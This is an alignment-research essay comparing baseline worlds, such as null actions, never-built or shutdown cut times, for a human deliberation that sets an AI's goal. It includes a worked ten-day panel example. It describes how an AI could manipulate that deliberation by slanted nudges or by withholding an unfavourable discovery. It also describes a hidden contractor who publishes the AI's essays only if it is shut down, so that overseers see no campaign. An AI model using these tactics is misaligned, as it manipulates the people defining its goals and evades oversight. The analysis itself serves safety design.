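Defenders of a counterfactual baseline can reply that an AI can shape people's actual judgements. Weaker systems have already shown some ability to do this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its audience, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. It also cites Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that result, but an AI could use the same ability to move people towards a verdict that is easier for it to satisfy.

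ARC's averaging protects against manipulation that depends on a rare, carefully chosen event, but it protects less against influence that is present in every future the AI considers. If the AI explains moral questions as sums of harms and benefits under all of its plans, the delegates in all those futures will tend to think that way. The average will include this habit and no delegate will stand out for having it, whereas a baseline world without the AI would exclude the AI's influence.

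Supporters of actual judgements can answer that people in such a world learn nothing from the AI, may be influenced by other AIs, and become harder to predict over time. These drawbacks are serious, but none of them lets the AI choose its own goal. The alternatives prevent that only to the extent that the honest answers, the averaging or the influence budget work, and none of these has been shown to work on a powerful AI.

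The two approaches can be combined. Christiano told Dai that the people in the chain could delegate to a process that predicts hypothetical people. Someone today could therefore hand the decision to the inhabitants of a world without the AI. A real person would then have endorsed the baseline world, though they would have to choose it before the AI had much chance to influence the choice.

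## Where the options part, with one example worked under each

A designer or an early delegate in Christiano's chain can learn from the problems with impact measures when choosing the baseline world. Some of these problems don't apply here, because an AI that pursues the deliberation's verdict does no worse if the real world diverges from the baseline world.

### Which impact-measure failures return

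The AI mostly loses its motive for offsetting. Suppose an AI that pursues $V_0$ cures a disease that would have persisted if it had taken null actions. The real world now differs from the baseline world, but people in the baseline world still reach the same conclusions, so the AI gains nothing by bringing the disease back. For the same reason, it has no motive to stop people from changing the real world unless the verdict calls for it. Krakovna's tradeoff between catching delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting also disappears, because there is no penalty to escape.

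The exceptions are designs in which the AI again benefits from closeness to the baseline. A stepwise AI that wants to keep today's goal benefits from preventing people's opinions from changing, and an AI with a capped allowance of influence benefits from moving opinions back toward the baseline.

Impact measures also need a way to tell serious changes from trivial ones. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the red-light example shows they must account for meaning to some degree, because a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the distance measure can handle this, since killing the pedestrian removes more options. A deliberation's verdict needs no distance measure, but it raises a similar problem, because a sound discovery and a piece of flattery may shift opinion by the same amount, and counting lost options does not obviously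 distinguish them.

Delayed effects are a problem here too. If an AI schedules a message before the cut, the message is already on its way in the baseline world, like the vase falling from the tall building. An impact measure therefore fails to penalize it. When the baseline world is used to reach a verdict that defines the AI's goal, the message helps determine that goal. This can happen whenever the cut comes after the AI has begun to act, so it affects a fixed shutdown date and the stepwise option but not $V_0$ or $V_\varnothing$.

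In another failure, the agent tampers with the counterfactual itself. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong's post, describes a robot that wants to reach a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red one changes. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one, while the long way round takes 46 steps. If the robot can bar itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next few turns, it incurs one penalty and then walks straight to the blue button without further penalties. This works because the penalty depends on what the robot could have done, so the robot can reduce it by ruling out moves it never intended to make.

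An AI whose goal depends on a hypothetical shutdown at T has a similar opportunity. It could leave persuasive essays with a contractor who will publish them if a daily signal stops. In the real world the signal continues, so nobody reads the essays, and people watching the AI for signs of a campaign would find none. In the baseline world the AI goes silent at T, so the contractor publishes the essays and they influence the verdict. An AI that pursues $V_0$ cannot do this, because in its baseline world it never hires the contractor.

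Krakovna compared the inaction baseline to a world in which nobody deploys the agent, where the agent is not responsible for a death. Using that world as the baseline for a deliberation creates a new problem, which is missing information. The person who died might have been one of the deliberators, and the survivors might have judged differently if they had known what the AI would have discovered.

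### A panel with ten days to decide

An invented example shows how far the options can diverge. A panel votes on day 10 on whether an AI should pursue goal A or goal B. A wins if its support is at least 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Support for A starts at 38 and stays there unless something moves it, and any change lasts until the vote. The AI can score 10 if the panel chooses A and 4 if it chooses B.

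Four things can raise support for A:

- The AI's ordinary work adds 1 point a day, without any intention to persuade.
- A deliberate nudge, such as a slanted briefing, adds 2 points and costs the AI 0.1 of its score.
- On day 4 the AI publishes a sound discovery, which adds 5 points.
- If nobody builds the AI, a rival's system adds 13 points by day 10.

If the AI stops at the end of day T, support on day 10 is

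$$S_T = 38 + T + D\,[T \ge 4] + 2n,$$

where D is what the discovery is worth, the bracket equals 1 if the AI has reached day 4 and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of nudges. The table also repeats the calculation for a discovery worth 15 points.

| Source of the verdict | Discovery worth 5 | Discovery worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Null actions throughout | 38, B | 38, B |
| Never built | 51, A | 51, A |
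| Shutdown after day 5, no nudge | 48, B | 58, A |
| Shutdown after day 5, one nudge | 50, A | 60, A |
| Nothing from the present step on | B until day 7, when support reaches 50, then A | B until day 4, when support reaches 57, then A |
| The panel's actual decision | 53, A | 63, A |
| For comparison, the discovery alone | 43, B | 53, A |

If the discovery is the only sound reason to change one's mind, designers would want the answers in the last row, which are B when the discovery is small and A when it is large. Null actions give B in both cases, which is wrong for the large discovery. With these numbers, the panel's opinion on the first day gives the same result. A world where the AI was never built gives A in both cases. That is right for the large discovery only by luck, because the panel in that world never hears of it and the rival supplies all 13 points.

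A shutdown after day 5 gives the right answer in both cases as long as the AI doesn't nudge. When the discovery is small, however, a nudge raises the score from 4 to 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and the AI would still gain from nudging if it took anything less than 6 points off the score. An earlier shutdown does not solve this. If the AI can nudge once a day, a shutdown after day 3 is safe, because three days of work and three nudges bring support only to 47. But the discovery arrives on day 4, and any shutdown late enough to include it also gives the AI time to choose the verdict. With a shutdown on the evening of day 4, two nudges bring support to 51.

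The stepwise AI's goal changes from B to A on day 7 without any nudge. The AI can foresee that its own work will cause this change, and if it plans for it, it may push the panel toward B. Suppose nudges work equally well in reverse. Two of them, with a total penalty of 0.2, would keep support below 50 until the vote. That is worthwhile if, judged by B, a future spent on A would be worse by more than 0.2. In that case, the same AI facing the same panel would campaign for A under a fixed shutdown date and for B under the stepwise option.

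Under the panel's actual decision, the AI seems to have no reason to nudge, but only because its ordinary work has already raised support above 50. Real panels are less predictable, so suppose final support is normally distributed around each figure in the table, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One nudge then raises the chance of A in the actual decision from about 73% to 84%. That gain is worth about 0.7 to the AI, seven times what it loses by nudging. With the day-5 shutdown, one nudge raises the chance of A from about 34% to 50%, a gain worth about 0.9.

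### How much influence the agent keeps

By day 10 the AI's ordinary work has added ten points, and a deliberate nudge would add two. Removing the AI's motive to nudge therefore addresses only the smaller part of its influence. Whether that is enough depends on how much an AI changes opinion without trying to.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, built agents without that motive. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their agent scores each plan as if the delicate part had developed along a baseline, so it gains nothing by changing that part. In one small test, an ice cream will melt unless the agent takes a short path, which a person is blocking. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and scores 10, while the new agent goes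 the long way round and scores 1. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the new agent takes the short path, much as a stepwise AI takes whatever has already happened as given.

Their second test was a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, run with 100 random seeds. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and compared three baselines:

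- A *policy baseline* predicts how preferences would develop under a default policy, here random recommendations. In their classification, Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual construction belongs here.
- A *state baseline* uses a simple rule for how preferences develop, here that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular with them at every step.
- A *fixed state* keeps preferences as they were at the start.

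All three baselines reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. None stopped the drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of the same topic, which changes their preferences whether or not the recommender has an incentive to. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

In the simulation, exposure changes preferences by assumption, so the result shows that removing the motive can fail, but not how badly it would fail with real people. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. One counterexample can disprove stability, but they think proving it is hard. They suggest that political preferences may be reasonably stable because these preferences already withstand competing pressures.

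*Constructive Alignment* cites research that gives a reason for doubt. People tend to value something more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Their preferences are weak or uncertain on many of the questions that a long deliberation has to answer. An AI's ordinary conduct may change a half-formed view about the moral standing of digital minds more easily than it changes settled party loyalties.

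A long trial could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign groups to different assistants, none of which gains by influencing its users, and have every group deliberate on the same unsettled question, then withdraw the assistants for a year before asking for a conclusion. If the conclusions no longer depended on which assistant a group had used, a late cut time would look fairly safe, at least for systems like those in the trial. If they still did, designers would have a strong reason to prefer a baseline world that excludes the AI's conduct from the start. The trial should include several kinds of assistant, because finding that one kind has no lasting influence would be weak evidence about the others.

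### How much sound information is lost

With a cut time of zero, the panel never hears of the discovery, however important it is. In their comparison of eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues make a similar complaint about judging an AI by the preferences people would have had if it had done nothing. They say this gives up the chance for the AI to help people improve their values beyond what they would have reached alone.

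Researchers can occasionally compare real people with and without a system. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which some participants lost access to Facebook. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Removing the platform took away both its information and its influence, as a baseline world would. However, a social network is a poor stand-in for an AI that makes discoveries.

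Someone who wants to keep the information and discard the influence needs a way to tell them apart. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences shift over time, and distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI should ideally follow, from others that designers might want to ignore. If people's later decisions reflect deliberation over all the information in front of them, the AI should follow them. Whether a change should be followed or ignored, designers have to understand the mechanism behind it. The panel example stipulates the mechanism, but in real life someone who has learned something and someone misled by a slanted briefing may both say that they thought it over.

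Truth alone is not a sufficient test either. Suppose the AI has also made a second sound discovery, which would lower support for A by 12 points, and withholds it. Everything the panel hears is true, but it hears only the discovery that raises support by 15 points, so support for A reaches 53 and the panel chooses A. With both discoveries, support would be 41 and the panel would choose B.

One compromise is to take the verdict from a world without the AI but give the people there a dossier of its findings. In the example, this gives the answers in the comparison row. The AI should not compile the dossier, for the reason just given. Independent experts could choose the questions in advance and publish every answer they can verify, regardless of which verdict it supports. This would carry over facts but not the experience of living with the AI, and it would work only for findings people can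 check.

Researchers could test how much a dossier leaves out by comparing three groups that deliberate on the same question. The first would have neither the AI nor the dossier, the second would have only the dossier, and the third would have both. If the second and third groups reached the same conclusions, designers could exclude the AI from the baseline world without losing much. If their conclusions differed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the difference could come from worthwhile experience or from manipulation. Researchers could then tell the second group how the third had reasoned and see whether its members changed their minds. If they came to agree, that would be some evidence that the third group had learned something, but a persuasive account could also manipulate the second group.

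### How well designers can define and predict the baseline world

If the baseline is the world in which nobody built the AI, the verdict depends on a forecast of the rival's influence. If the rival added 11 points instead of 13, support would be 49 and the panel would choose B. With null actions as the baseline, the forecast could be almost 12 points too low without changing the verdict. That margin assumes nobody repairs or replaces the idle machine, so a realistic forecast would be less secure than the example suggests.

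Designers have to define the baseline world before they can predict it, and researchers disagree on what doing nothing means even for a recommender system. Carroll and colleagues counted ordinary news as the null action in their 2024 comparison. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations instead. Their ideal baseline was how preferences would develop in someone who could see and absorb all the available content, but no data on such people can exist. Random recommendations remove the recommender's choices, but they can still shift preferences, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

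Armstrong and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty. If an AI learns its goal by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that pick out the right events in the world. A value-defining deliberation would need such definitions for the participants, the verdict and the AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while they run. In the 2024 comparison, Carroll and colleagues add that where inaction is especially hard to define, designers should be even more cautious about what influence an AI might have.

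The 2022 paper also tested whether a model could predict how users' preferences would develop under random recommendations. The researchers simulated users whose preferences changed as they used a recommender, and trained the model on 7,500 short histories that recorded only what each user saw and chose. For a group of 1,000 simulated users, the predicted pattern was similar to the true one.

The model was less accurate when the researchers used it to score a recommender. One of their measures was how well the chosen content would suit the preferences that users would have had under random recommendations. For a recommender trained only for long-term engagement, the true score was −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. The estimates still ranked the recommenders trained to avoid shifting preferences above those trained only for engagement, which is what a company choosing between systems needs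 to know. But if an AI has to decide whether people in the baseline world would favour or reject something, an estimate with the wrong sign gives it the wrong goal.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had to specify how preferences lead to choices. Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so researchers can check a model only against behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects their method needs. Designers also have to make assumptions about how chance events in the two worlds are related, and these are hard to justify outside a simulator.

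The stepwise option avoids part of this difficulty, but in the panel example it gives the AI a new goal on day 7. Everitt and colleagues note that a goal set by something outside the agent's influence is harder to specify and takes more computation.

Comparison communities offer the most direct test of such forecasts. Suppose some towns agreed to live without advanced AI for ten years while similar towns used it freely. Researchers could study only the towns with AI, publish forecasts of what people in the other towns would conclude on a list of unsettled questions, and then ask those people. If the forecasts were still accurate after five and ten years, the case for $V_0$ would be much stronger. If the errors grew every year until they exceeded the margins by which people decided, designers would have reason to prefer a later cut time or people's actual judgements. The towns without AI would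 have to be well isolated, since news, trade and visitors would otherwise bring in its influence.
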